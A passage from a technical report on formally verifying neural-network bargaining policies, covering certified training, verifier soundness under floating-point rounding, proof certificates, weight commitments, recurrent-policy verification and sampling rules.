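One way to get such a network is *certified training*, which computes guaranteed bounds during training and penalises the network when they are too loose. This can make the policy worse at bargaining. In the small bargaining network, intervals gave a lower limit of 0.30 on the demand. Training with a penalty for any limit below 0.45 might shrink the weights of both hidden units from 0.4 to 0.25, which raises the limit to 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45 and proves that the policy keeps its promise. But the true minimum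 demand also rises, from 0.50 to 0.575. The original policy never broke its promise, yet the retrained one would lose deals with counterparts who would have agreed to 50 but not to 57.5.

The best recent figures on certified training come from the 60,000 image queries behind the competition's benchmark of difficult cases. The table gives Ladner and colleagues' results for the six networks, each tested on 10,000 images. An image counts as "proved" if the network classifies it correctly and α,β-CROWN proved that no colour change up to the stated size alters the classification.

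| Images and size of change | Network | Correct | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

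In total, 2,994 queries remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each, even though all six networks had been through certified training. On CIFAR-10, training for the larger change left far fewer timeouts, but the networks also classified far fewer images correctly.

The timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. With changes of 2/255, the standard network has more proved images than the wide one. But if every query that timed out were true, the wide network would lead by about 74.6% to 72.6%. Ladner and colleagues warn that improvements in certified training have limited practical value if verifiers can't establish the resulting guarantees in a reasonable time.

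A bargaining policy has far fewer inputs than an image classifier, which should make its bounds easier to tighten. Another common technique is to train the network so that most of its units are stable. If only ten units can switch, a verifier needs at most 1,024 linear programmes, however many other units there are. This training restricts an image classifier relatively little, because a unit can be stable around one image and still switch between images. For a bargaining policy, the guarantee must cover the whole range of situations, and a unit that is stable over that whole range never switches. A policy with very few unstable units is therefore close to a linear function and may respond poorly to deadlines or tough opponents.

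The owner can also choose a design for which the query is easy. One option is a two-level lattice, as in TLLVerifyBench, though the order of the minimums and maximums matters. Suppose the policy takes the maximum within each of several groups and then the minimum across groups. The demand falls below the threshold only if every function in some group does so at the same input, and one linear programme per group can check this, whatever the number of inputs. Written this way, the bargaining network is

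y = min(0.7, max(0.5, 0.7 − 0.4z)).

The first group contains only 0.7 and the second only 0.5, so neither can fall below 0.45. But a complicated policy may need very many groups. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* acknowledges a related limit: its results don't address how much a network of a given size can express.

### Making an easy network hard

Relusplitter, the rewriting program that a bluffing owner could use to cause timeouts, makes stable units unstable without changing the output. For example, suppose a unit's value v always lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The unit is stable, so straight-line bounds follow it exactly. But v is also equal to

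0.3 + ReLU(v − 0.3) − ReLU(0.3 − v),

and both ReLUs in this formula are unstable. Relaxing them separately leaves an error of up to 0.05 in each direction, which the verifier can remove only by splitting or by finding the link between the two units.

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen proposed the Relusplitter benchmark because many existing test queries had become too easy or too hard to show differences between modern verifiers. They rewrote networks from older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, and tripled the time limit for the rewritten versions.

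If networks that are easy to verify perform nearly as well as hard ones, an owner who offers a hard one gives the other side a reason for suspicion. In the opening example, being believed was worth 20 units to the first agent, so an honest owner should accept an easier network if it reduces the payoff by less than 20 units per deal. But some policies have to handle many issues or read free text, and a small, simple network might reduce their payoff by more than that. Honest owners of these policies would then offer hard networks too. For a transformer that reads messages of unlimited length, some queries are undecidable.

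## What a verdict of "proved" rests on

A verifier proves a theorem about a formula, but the other side of a negotiation wants to know what a computer will do. The theorem helps only if the computer's arithmetic stays close to the formula's and the network in the proof is the one that makes the offers. The other side also has to trust the verifier's code, because the theorem's correctness depends on it.

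### Rounding

Most verifiers treat a network's numbers as real numbers with unlimited digits. Computers mostly use *floating-point* numbers and round after every operation, keeping about 16 significant digits in double precision and about 7 in single precision.

In exact arithmetic, the small bargaining network never demands less than 0.50, so its owner might announce a threshold of exactly 0.50. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the demand is 0.7 − 0.4 + 0.2. A computer that works from left to right in double precision gets 0.49999999999999994, and one that adds 0.7 and 0.2 first gets 0.4999999999999999. Either way, the deployed policy crosses the threshold, although the exact formula does not. The shortfall is negligible, about 10⁻¹⁴ units on a surplus of 100, but it reverses the verdict.

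The remedy is to prove slightly more than the owner promises. If E is a guaranteed limit on the total rounding error and the verifier shows that

f(x) ≥ r + E for all x in X,

then the deployed network never demands less than r. With a threshold of 0.45, the bargaining network has a margin of 0.05. One run of it involves about ten roundings of less than 10⁻⁷ each in single precision, so the margin is tens of thousands of times larger than it needs to be.

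The floor from the previous section, y′ = 0.45 + ReLU(y − 0.45), needs no margin. Adding a non-negative number to 0.45 never gives a result below the computer's stored value for 0.45, even after rounding. The floor therefore holds whatever errors occur earlier in the network, as long as the network outputs a number.

### Attacks that exploit rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that an attacker can find such errors deliberately. They dimmed images until MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on MILP, could only just prove that no small change would alter a network's answer. They then took the verifier's worst-case image and changed its pixels at random, by up to two ten-millionths at a time, until the network gave a different answer. This worked in 82 of 320 cases (64 images, each tested with five ways of running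 the network). An owner who announces the highest threshold that a verifier will prove puts its policy in the same position, because the proof only just succeeds.

CROWN could not verify any of the dimmed digit images, so its loose bounds acted as an accidental margin. But Jia and Rinard also got a false proof from CROWN when they designed the network themselves, as a bargaining agent's owner can. They warn against choosing a margin by rule of thumb, because a designer can scale up a network's outputs and the rounding errors with them. The limit E has to come from an analysis of the network and the program that runs it.

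In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) went further and built networks whose behavior depends on where they run. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 because rounding removes the 1, while in double precision it equals 1. A unit that computes this sum can switch the rest of the network between two behaviors. One of their digit classifiers was right 98.11% of the time in one precision and 0.11% in the other. Other versions responded to the order of addition, which varies with the software, the processor and the number of images in a batch. A dishonest owner could use the same trick to build a policy that rejects offers below 45 on the verifier's machine but accepts 25 on the owner's server.

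Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All of them missed the precision trick and the hardest of the three order tricks, though no environment in the study triggered that order trick. A more precise verifier doesn't solve the problem, because the deployed network still rounds its calculations.

Fixing the environment does help. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are sound for the deployed network if they are computed with exactly the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules. This is easy for a policy with a few thousand weights, which can run on a single processor thread in a fixed order. Jia and Rinard suggest another method: restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps, so that rounding the output removes any error. Exact repeatability is harder to achieve for large models on GPUs. According to *TAO* (2025),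 systems that provide it are noticeably slower and take noticeably more engineering effort.

The gap has not yet been closed. PyRAT's developers describe their verifier as sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies the problem for certificates based on how quickly a network's output can change.

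### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted a counterexample that satisfied the specification within a small tolerance. This effectively changed the property being checked, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another received credit for refuting it.

Ladner and colleagues describe the stricter 2026 rule for counterexamples. The input must lie exactly within the specified limits, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output exactly meets the definition of a failure, the counterexample is valid. If it misses by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but its answer cannot count against a tool that reported "proved".

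Suppose a tool reports a situation in which it calculates a demand of 0.44999, below the threshold of 0.45, but the reference program calculates 0.45003. The tool keeps its points, but it has not shown that the policy crosses its threshold. The organisers acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on numerical details and that their rule only makes the outcome repeatable. Two negotiating parties could do the same by agreeing that the agent's offer is whatever one named version of one program computes on one type of processor.

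### Bugs in the verifier

The 2026 competition also counted how often each tool gave an incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Eight of the thirteen tools did so at least once.

| Tool | Instances solved | Incorrect, or no valid counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
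| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |

Agate's figure looks worse than it is. The tool was an early implementation by a single developer, and a last-minute bug garbled the counterexamples it wrote out. Such errors do little harm in a negotiation, because running the network once exposes them. A false "proved" is far more dangerous, but the list doesn't separate the two kinds of error. Vibecheck, whose code an AI system wrote, is not on the list.

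A clean competition record is limited evidence that a tool's "proved" verdicts are correct, because the organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. They catch a false "proved" only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. If the counterexample is hard to find, every tool could be wrong without anyone noticing.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) deals with this by training networks to give wrong answers at a few chosen points and right answers almost everywhere else. This is meant to hide the counterexamples from the usual gradient searches, so that the verifier has to attempt a proof. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed real bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The 2026 competition included 60 SoundnessBench instances, some with planted counterexamples. For future competitions, Ladner and colleagues plan to explore judging tools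 against the correct verdict where it is known in advance, which would expose a false "proved" even if no tool found the counterexample.

The other side in a negotiation could run a similar test. It would train a few small policies that cross the threshold at one secret point, mix them with policies that never cross it, and check whether the owner's verifier can tell them apart. A pass would be reassuring, but the verifier could still have a bug that only the owner knows how to trigger.

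### Proofs that a small program can check

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls it close to infeasible to prove the correctness of a mature verifier, which is a large library running on several kinds of hardware. The verifier can instead produce a *proof certificate*, a record of its reasoning that a much smaller program, the *proof checker*, can go through independently. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that only the checker then has to be correct.

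*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a tree-shaped certificate. Each fork records a split, and each end point, or *leaf*, contains numbers that rule out a counterexample in that case. The certificate for the bargaining network needs one fork, on the concession unit, and two leaves.

Take the case z ≥ 0, where c = z, and suppose some situation gave a demand of 0.45 or less. Two inequalities would then hold:

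−0.4z + 0.4s ≤ −0.25

z − s ≤ 0.5.

The first inequality restates the low demand, and the second holds because the stopping unit outputs at least z − 0.5. Multiplying the second by 0.4 and adding it to the first cancels both variables and leaves 0 ≤ −0.05, which is impossible, so the leaf only has to contain the multipliers 1 and 0.4. In the case z ≤ 0, the inequalities are 0.4s ≤ −0.25 and −s ≤ 0, and the same multipliers give 0 ≤ −0.25.

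*Farkas' lemma*, a classical result, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a finite list of linear inequalities has no solution. Finding them may take a long search, but checking them is easy. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the test: no multiplier is negative, the variables cancel, and the number left on the right is below zero.

The checker visits the leaves one by one. It must also confirm that the splits cover every case, that the inequalities come from the network, and that any narrower ranges the verifier derived follow from permitted rules. If rounding caused an error in the verifier's proof, the arithmetic fails at some leaf and the checker warns the user. A slower, more precise solver can then try to repair that leaf without redoing the rest.

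Certificates can be large, because each leaf needs its own multipliers. As a rough estimate, a network with 300 ReLUs has about 900 inequalities per leaf, three for each ReLU. A search that ended with a million leaves could produce up to 900 million multipliers, or about 7 gigabytes. Checking one leaf should take about as many multiplications as running the network once, though exact fractions are much slower to multiply than floating-point numbers.

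The checker can have bugs too. Marabou's original checker was written in C++, and Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, note that its use of floating-point arithmetic raised doubts about its reliability. They rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved properties of the new version, including its use of Farkas' lemma. An earlier report, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), describes several checking modes, which are useful because unlimited precision makes large proofs harder to handle.

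This arrangement suits two parties who distrust each other. The owner can search for a proof with any verifier, on any hardware, for as long as it likes, and the other side needs only a checker that it chose itself. If the owner invents a certificate for a false promise, the multipliers will fail the check. The competition doesn't yet require verifiers to provide this evidence, and Ladner and colleagues call requiring it a longer-term goal.

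Even with a certificate, the owner needs a margin for rounding error, because the certificate usually proves the promise only for real-number arithmetic. The checker also needs the network's weights, and an opponent who has them can work out how the agent will respond to every offer. The opponent could discover, for example, that an agent with a threshold of 45 always settles for 46 in the last round.

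### Which network is negotiating

A proof applies to one set of weights. Suppose the owner trains the bargaining network a little further and the weight on the stopping unit falls from 0.4 to 0.25. The demand at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 becomes 0.7 − 0.4 + 0.125 = 0.425, which breaks the promise. *Quantisation*, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory and time, changes the weights too, so the owner has to verify the quantised version.

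A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short string that changes if any weight changes, solves part of this problem. The owner publishes the fingerprint, and anyone who holds the weights file can check that it is the one used in the proof. But the fingerprint doesn't show that the agent uses that file. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes the same problem with companies that sell access to language models, where at present only contracts deter a company from quietly swapping in a cheaper or quantised model.

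In *attestation*, a chip with a protected area takes a fingerprint of the program and weights it has loaded, then signs that fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in. The other side then has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences instead of the owner.

*TAO* avoids special hardware by letting others rerun the computation and dispute the result. It allows differences that rounding could explain, and narrows a dispute to a single operation that takes little compute to check. The margin in the threshold proof would have to be larger than the differences *TAO* allows.

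A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. In Wang's system, NanoZK, the provider publishes a kind of fingerprint of the weights, called a commitment. For each answer, the provider then proves separately for each layer that the layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights. A chain of fingerprints links the layers, so the provider cannot change the values between them.

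Wang measured the computation required on one ordinary processor without a GPU. A transformer consists of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different words, and a part made of ordinary layers. Its width is the number of values that represent each word.

| Width | Proving the attention part | Checking the attention part | Proving a whole block |
|---|---|---|---|
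| 16 | 0.9 s | 0.013 s | 6.1 s |
| 64 | 22.0 s | 0.365 s | 39.5 s |
| 128 | 92.9 s | 1.7 s | 94.2 s |
| 256 | 184.3 s | 3.4 s | ran out of memory |

These times exclude a setup step that took nearly nine minutes for the attention part at width 128, though the provider can reuse it. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has twelve blocks and a width of 768. Wang's figure of about 68 seconds per block at that size is a projection for a GPU, not a measurement.

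A small bargaining policy has no attention part and is more like the ordinary layers, which took about 6.3 seconds to prove and 0.022 seconds to check at every width up to 768. If a bargaining policy took as long, proving every move in a 20-round negotiation would take about two minutes. NanoZK computes with fixed-point numbers and lookup tables, so the owner should verify the version of the policy that uses them. That would also settle the order and precision of the arithmetic.

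Neither attestation nor a zero-knowledge proof stops the owner from switching networks later. Each covers a computation that has already happened, but the other side wants to know how the agent will respond to its next offer. The marketplace would therefore have to reject any offer or acceptance without valid evidence that it came from the committed weights. The owner could then abandon the talks, but it could not secretly switch to a network that concedes more in the last round.

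The evidence also has to show that the network received the real offer. A policy that rejects everything below 45 will accept 44 if its owner enters the offer as 60. The other side's offer therefore has to be a public part of the proof, even if the agent's outside option stays secret.

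## Policies with memory across bargaining rounds

The policies in earlier sections choose each move from the current round's inputs alone, so one proof over the input set covers every round. An agent that negotiates over many rounds may need more than that, because a counterpart's earlier offers are evidence of how far it will move. A *recurrent* network stores such evidence in a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that it carries from one round to the next. In each round it takes an observation o and a hidden state h, and produces a move and a new hidden state:

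(move, h′) = f(o, h).

The hidden state usually starts at zero and then depends on the negotiation so far. A proof that fixes it at zero therefore covers only the opening round. The policy might reject an offer of 40 after one history and accept it after another, even with the same number of rounds left.

### Two ways to remember pressure

Suppose a policy demands

y = 0.7 − 0.2h,

where h records how hard the counterpart has been pushing. In each round the counterpart applies some pressure c between 0 and 1. The hidden state starts at 0, and the demand drops below the threshold of 0.45 only if h exceeds 1.25.

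One version of the policy has a fading memory, h′ = 0.8h + 0.2c. Its guarantee follows from an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every update preserves. The invariant here is h ≤ 1, which holds at the start. If h is at most 1 before an update, then h′ is at most 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. The demand therefore never falls below 0.50, however long the talks last.

Another version accumulates pressure without decay, using the update h′ = h + 0.05c. After 25 updates, h can reach 1.25, which gives a demand of exactly 0.45, the lowest the threshold allows. After the 26th, h can reach 1.30 and the demand can fall to 0.44, below the threshold.

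| Updates | Lowest demand, fading memory | Lowest demand, accumulating memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 26 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

For the first 19 updates, the accumulating policy looks safer than the fading policy. It never lowers its demand by more than 0.01 in a round, while the fading policy can lower its demand by 0.04. Neither short test negotiations nor a limit on the change per round would reveal the problem.

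### Which hidden states can occur

Marzari and colleagues give a definition that takes the history into account. Write H* for the set of *feasible* hidden states, the ones that some real history of interaction can produce. For an observation o, the policy violates its promise if and only if

there is an h in H* for which f(o, h) crosses the threshold.

A threshold promise requires that no such h exists for any o in the input set.

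With a single memory unit, H* is easy to describe. After n updates, the accumulating policy's h can be anything from 0 to 0.05n. With several units it gets much harder, because the same history drives all of them and only some combinations can occur. Suppose a policy keeps a fading memory p of pressure and another, q, of its absence:

p′ = 0.8p + 0.2c

q′ = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − c)

y = 0.7 − 0.2p − 0.2q.

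Each memory can get arbitrarily close to 1, so a verifier that tracks a separate range for each has to allow p = q = 1, where the demand would be 0.30. No negotiation reaches that state, because adding the two updates gives p′ + q′ = 0.8(p + q) + 0.2, so the sum never exceeds 1 and the demand never falls below 0.50. The crossing at 0.30 is therefore a false alarm, and the verifier can rule it out only with an inequality that relates p and q.

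A trained network may have dozens of units with nonlinear updates, and nobody knows in advance which inequalities matter. Marzari and colleagues add that the feasible set depends on the policy itself, so an owner who retrains the network has to work out the set again.

### One copy of the network per round

The oldest remedy is *unrolling*, which Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) applied to agents in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*. The verifier makes one copy of the network for each round and passes each copy's hidden state to the next. This produces an ordinary feedforward network that takes the observations of all rounds at once. It contains no infeasible hidden states, so an exact verifier raises no false alarms of the kind above.

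Unrolling the accumulating policy for 26 updates gives

y = 0.7 − 0.01(c₁ + c₂ + … + c₂₆),

and a verifier immediately finds the crossing, which is full pressure in every round. With 25 updates it proves the promise.

Real policies are harder to verify because every copy adds its own ReLUs and inputs. Over 20 rounds, a policy with 100 ReLUs and five inputs becomes a network with 2,000 ReLUs and 100 inputs, which rules out splitting on inputs. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) timed three exact methods on a simulated moon lander whose policy has two recurrent layers of 32 units. They checked whether the lander's tilt stays within a limit after a given number of steps.

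| Steps | Unrolling | Recursive MILP | Recursive MILP with bounds first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 s | 6–7 s | 0.1 s or less |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 s | 78–84 s | 50–56 s |
| 6 | over 10,000 s | 93–114 s | 72–80 s |
| 10 | over 10,000 s | 1,392–2,241 s | 396–553 s |

*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) introduced the recursive method. It describes the hidden states reachable at each step in terms of those at the previous step, which takes fewer variables than a full set of copies. The 2025 version first propagates bounds from step to step, so the MILP solver doesn't have to split on units the bounds show to be stable. Even this version took roughly eight to eleven times as long for ten steps as for five.

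A proof for a fixed number of rounds is more useful in bargaining than in robotics, because negotiations often have deadlines. If talks end after ten rounds, a ten-round proof covers the whole negotiation, provided the agent resets its memory before each new one. Without a reset, the accumulating policy could cross its threshold in its third ten-round negotiation, even though it passes any ten-round check that starts from h = 0.

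### Invariants instead of copies

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) avoided the copies in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*. Their tool, RnnVerify, looks for an invariant automatically:

1. Turn the hidden state into an ordinary input and add the round number, t, as another. The resulting network is about the same size as the original.
2. Guess a limit on the hidden state that grows in a straight line, such as h ≤ α(t − 1).
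3. Ask a feedforward verifier whether one update can break the limit. If it can, raise α and try again.
4. If it can't, use the limit as the input range for h and check the promise. If the check fails, lower α and go back to step 3.

For the accumulating policy, the best choice is α = 0.05, which proves the promise for exactly 25 updates. For the fading policy, the first update can raise h to 0.2, so α must be at least 0.2, and the line then allows h = 1.4 after seven updates. The method proves this policy's promise for only six updates, although it holds forever, because a line that starts at zero cannot express the constant limit h ≤ 1.

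Guessing the limits is even harder with several memory units, because the limit on one unit usually depends on the limits on the others, and loosening one can invalidate the rest. Jacoby and colleagues therefore used a MILP solver to choose all the limits together.

RnnVerify was tested on six networks that recognise speakers from recordings. Each network has about 220 units, but only one or two layers have memory, with two, four or eight memory units per layer. The 2,850 queries were checks of whether small changes to a recording, over 2 to 20 time steps, could make the runner-up speaker score at least as high as the network's original answer. In 1,919 cases (67%), RnnVerify proved that they could not, with a median time of 5.39 seconds, and the other 931 were inconclusive. On a smaller network, it answered a query over 180 time steps in 2.5 seconds, while an unrolling tool was still running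 after 24 hours. The success rate generally fell as the number of steps grew, because the limits kept rising while the actual values usually did not, as with the fading policy.

The 2025 method of Hosseini and colleagues doesn't need a template. One of its searches starts from the initial hidden states and keeps adding whatever the next round can reach, until nothing new appears. On the fading policy this search would never finish, because the highest possible h rises through 0.2, 0.36 and 0.488 towards 1 without reaching it. A search in the opposite direction works better. It starts from every hidden state in a wide range, say 0 to 2, and applies the update to the whole range. The top of the range falls to 1.8, then 1.64, and is below 1.25 after seven updates. The promise also holds for the first seven updates from h = 0, so it holds forever.

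Hosseini and colleagues used these searches to check whether policies that balance a pole on a cart would keep it within given limits indefinitely. They proved this for a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units, and each query took less than 12 seconds. For a policy with a single layer of 32 units, one query took about two hours and two others exceeded the 10,000-second time limit. These guarantees are for a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart's physics.

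Hosseini and colleagues point out that a recurrent network with unlimited precision can simulate any computer program. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether an output will ever exceed a given number. If the number of rounds is fixed, the problem is decidable, though solving it may be very slow.

### Estimating how often the policy fails

In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) learn an approximate description of the feasible set rather than seek an exact one. While a policy trains, their method, RNN-ProVe, records which hidden states occur in which situations. It then trains a classifier on these records to recognise feasible hidden states. To check a situation, it draws hidden states at random, discards those that the classifier rejects, and runs the policy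 on the rest. It then estimates the share of feasible hidden states that lead to a forbidden action.

A standard statistical inequality gives the number of samples required. For a total error of at most 5 percentage points with 99.9% confidence, and a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time, RNN-ProVe needs about 10,400 samples to validate the classifier and another 10,400 to test the policy.

Marzari and Marchesini tested this on grids where an agent must reach a goal without hitting obstacles and sees only the neighbouring cells. The table gives the average share of hidden states that led to a forbidden move, based on a million random draws. The margins are in percentage points and hold with 99% confidence.

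| Grid | Memory units | All hidden states | Hidden states judged feasible | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.00 |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% | 1.05 |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | 4.94% | 0.79% | 2.61 |

The difference between the two middle columns shows how badly infeasible states can distort a check. On the smallest grid, ignoring feasibility would overstate the failure rate about seventeenfold. A much slower method that used linear bounds instead of sampling gave results close to RNN-ProVe's on the two smaller grids (1.43% and 13.01%), but took about 4 and 18 minutes. It timed out after 45 minutes on the largest grid. RNN-ProVe's sampling took about 0.02 seconds on each grid. In a different task, where two agents have to push a box together, RNN-ProVe gave failure rates of 1.18% on a 10 × 10 grid and 1.73% on a 20 × 20 grid.

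These estimates are too weak to support a promise that the policy never crosses a threshold. A failure rate of 0.79% with a margin of 2.61 points is compatible with no failures and also with a rate above 3%, and the guarantee holds only with a stated probability. Drawing more samples narrows the margin, but never below the classifier's error rate. The method also assumes a limited number of situations and observations, so an owner would have to round offers to fixed steps.

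The classifier is a bigger problem when the other side is an opponent. It learns what is feasible from the negotiations in training, and Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that their certificates depend on how well training covers the feasible histories. An opponent could make a sequence of offers that never came up in training and drive the policy into a hidden state that the classifier would have rejected as infeasible. Marzari and Marchesini argue that exact worst-case verification is a poor fit for policies that depend on history, which may be reasonable for a warehouse robot whose failures stay rare. But an opponent in a negotiation chooses the history and can repeat one that makes the policy fail.

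### Opponents who can make any move

Hosseini and colleagues treat the environment as *non-deterministic*. After each action, a rule gives the set of states that might come next, without assigning them probabilities, and the property must hold along every possible path. In the moon lander, this allows for unpredictable wind. In a negotiation, it would allow the counterpart to make any move the protocol permits.

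If the threshold holds for every permitted sequence of moves, it also holds against opponents who plan ahead, because a strategy only selects one of those sequences. Verification therefore doesn't require knowing the opponent's goals, even though Marzari and colleagues list strategic opponents among the open problems of the field. A guarantee about results, however, such as earning at least 55 on average, would depend on how opponents actually behave.

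The only safe restrictions to assume on the counterpart are rules that the platform enforces. An owner could make the proof easier by also assuming a model of how the counterpart behaves. Suppose records of past negotiations show that average pressure never exceeds 0.5. Under that assumption, the accumulating policy's h is at most 0.025n after n updates, and the promise appears to hold for 50 updates instead of 25. But a counterpart who applies full pressure from the start still gets a demand of 0.44 after 26 updates. The records describe people who had not seen the proof, and publishing it gives later counterparts a reason to push harder. The counterpart who most needs convincing is also the one planning to hold out, and the proof doesn't apply to that negotiation.

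### Memory that stays in a box

Some recurrent networks limit their own hidden states by design. In a *gated recurrent unit* (GRU), a common type, each number in the hidden state follows the rule

h′ = z × h + (1 − z) × g,

where g is a new value between −1 and 1 and z, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value to keep. The new hidden state is a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range. The fading memory is a simple case with z fixed at 0.8. *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (2020) proves the limit for inputs between −1 and 1, and shows that a hidden state that starts outside the range moves towards it exponentially fast. *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit neural networks* (2026) proves the same limit for a simplified unit with two-thirds of the parameters, for any inputs whatsoever.

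For such a network the owner can treat the hidden state as n additional inputs, each from −1 to 1, and ask the verifier to prove that

f(o, h) keeps the threshold for all o in X and all h in [−1, 1]ⁿ.

This query covers a single run of the network. If it succeeds, the promise holds for any number of rounds, and proving it requires no model of the counterpart. The promise holds even if the agent carries over its memory from earlier deals or the owner secretly starts the talks from a different hidden state within the box.

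The drawback is that the box includes all the infeasible states. The grid experiments suggest that an ordinary trained policy can behave much worse on those than on the states it reaches, so the verifier may well return a false alarm. A policy with 64 memory units also has 64 more inputs than one without memory, and a GRU's smooth activations are harder to verify exactly than ReLUs.

The owner can avoid most of this by adding the same floor as before, which limits the demand in every hidden state, including those of the accumulating policy. The earlier fix for acceptance needs a limit, K, on how far the score for accepting can exceed the score for rejecting. With a GRU, interval bounds over the box give a K that works in every round. With an accumulating memory, the gap between the scores can keep growing, so a K that is large enough for 25 rounds may be too small for 50.

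## Policies that choose at random

The policies discussed so far always make the same move given the same situation and memory. Many trained policies instead assign each action a probability and draw one at random. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list adversarial environments among the reasons for using such policies. In bargaining, random choices make an agent harder to predict for an opponent who has its weights. But the guarantee that the agent never crosses the threshold must then hold for every move it might draw.

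### Why "never" fails

The usual way to turn scores into probabilities is *softmax*. If the actions have scores s₁ to sₙ, action i has probability

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + … + e^(sₙ/T)).

A lower *temperature*, T, makes the policy favour high scores more strongly. Since e raised to any finite power is positive, every action has some chance of being chosen, including the forbidden ones.

The earlier policy scored 1.2 for accepting an offer of 44, 1.1 for rejecting it and 1.5 for countering. If it always picks the action with the highest score, it counters. If it samples using softmax at temperature 1, it accepts 31% of the time, rejects 28% and counters 41%. A proof about the highest-scoring action therefore doesn't apply to a policy that samples. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes earlier work that handled random policies by always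 taking the most probable action. That method would miss the 31% chance of accepting 44.

A verifier can still limit the chance of a crossing. Suppose it proves that, for every offer below 45, the best permitted action outscores accepting by at least g. Then

probability of accepting ≤ 1/(1 + e^(g/T)).

To prove the gap, the verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an offer below 45 where every permitted score is less than g above the score for accepting. The search only compares the network's outputs with each other, so an ordinary ReLU verifier can do it without handling the exponentials.

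With a gap of 10 and a temperature of 1, the limit is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, or one decision in 22,000. Halving the temperature lowers it to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The limit is higher when more than one action is forbidden. For example, suppose an agent demands a whole number from 0 to 100 and 45 of those demands are forbidden. If each forbidden demand scores 10 below the best permitted one, their total probability can reach 0.2%.

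### Removing forbidden actions before the draw

The simplest way to restore the guarantee that the policy never accepts an offer below 45 is a *mask*, which sets the score for accepting such an offer to minus infinity. Softmax then gives accepting a probability of exactly zero, whatever the network computes. The other side only has to check a few lines of code to confirm that the mask receives the real offer, runs before every draw and always leaves at least one permitted action.

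Other common rules remove unlikely actions rather than forbidden ones. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k highest-scoring actions. *Top-p* sampling keeps actions in order of probability, most likely first, until their total probability reaches p. Both rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 before drawing an action.

| Rule | What must hold in every situation for "never" to be true |
|---|---|
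| Plain softmax | Nothing can make it true if a forbidden action is available |
| Highest score | A permitted action outscores every forbidden one |
| Top-k | At least k permitted actions outscore every forbidden one |
| Top-p | The permitted actions ranked above every forbidden one have a total probability of at least p |
| Mask | The mask runs correctly, whatever the scores |

Truncation can make a violation more likely. In the example above, top-2 sampling drops rejection and keeps acceptance, whose probability rises from 31% to 43%. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps all three actions.

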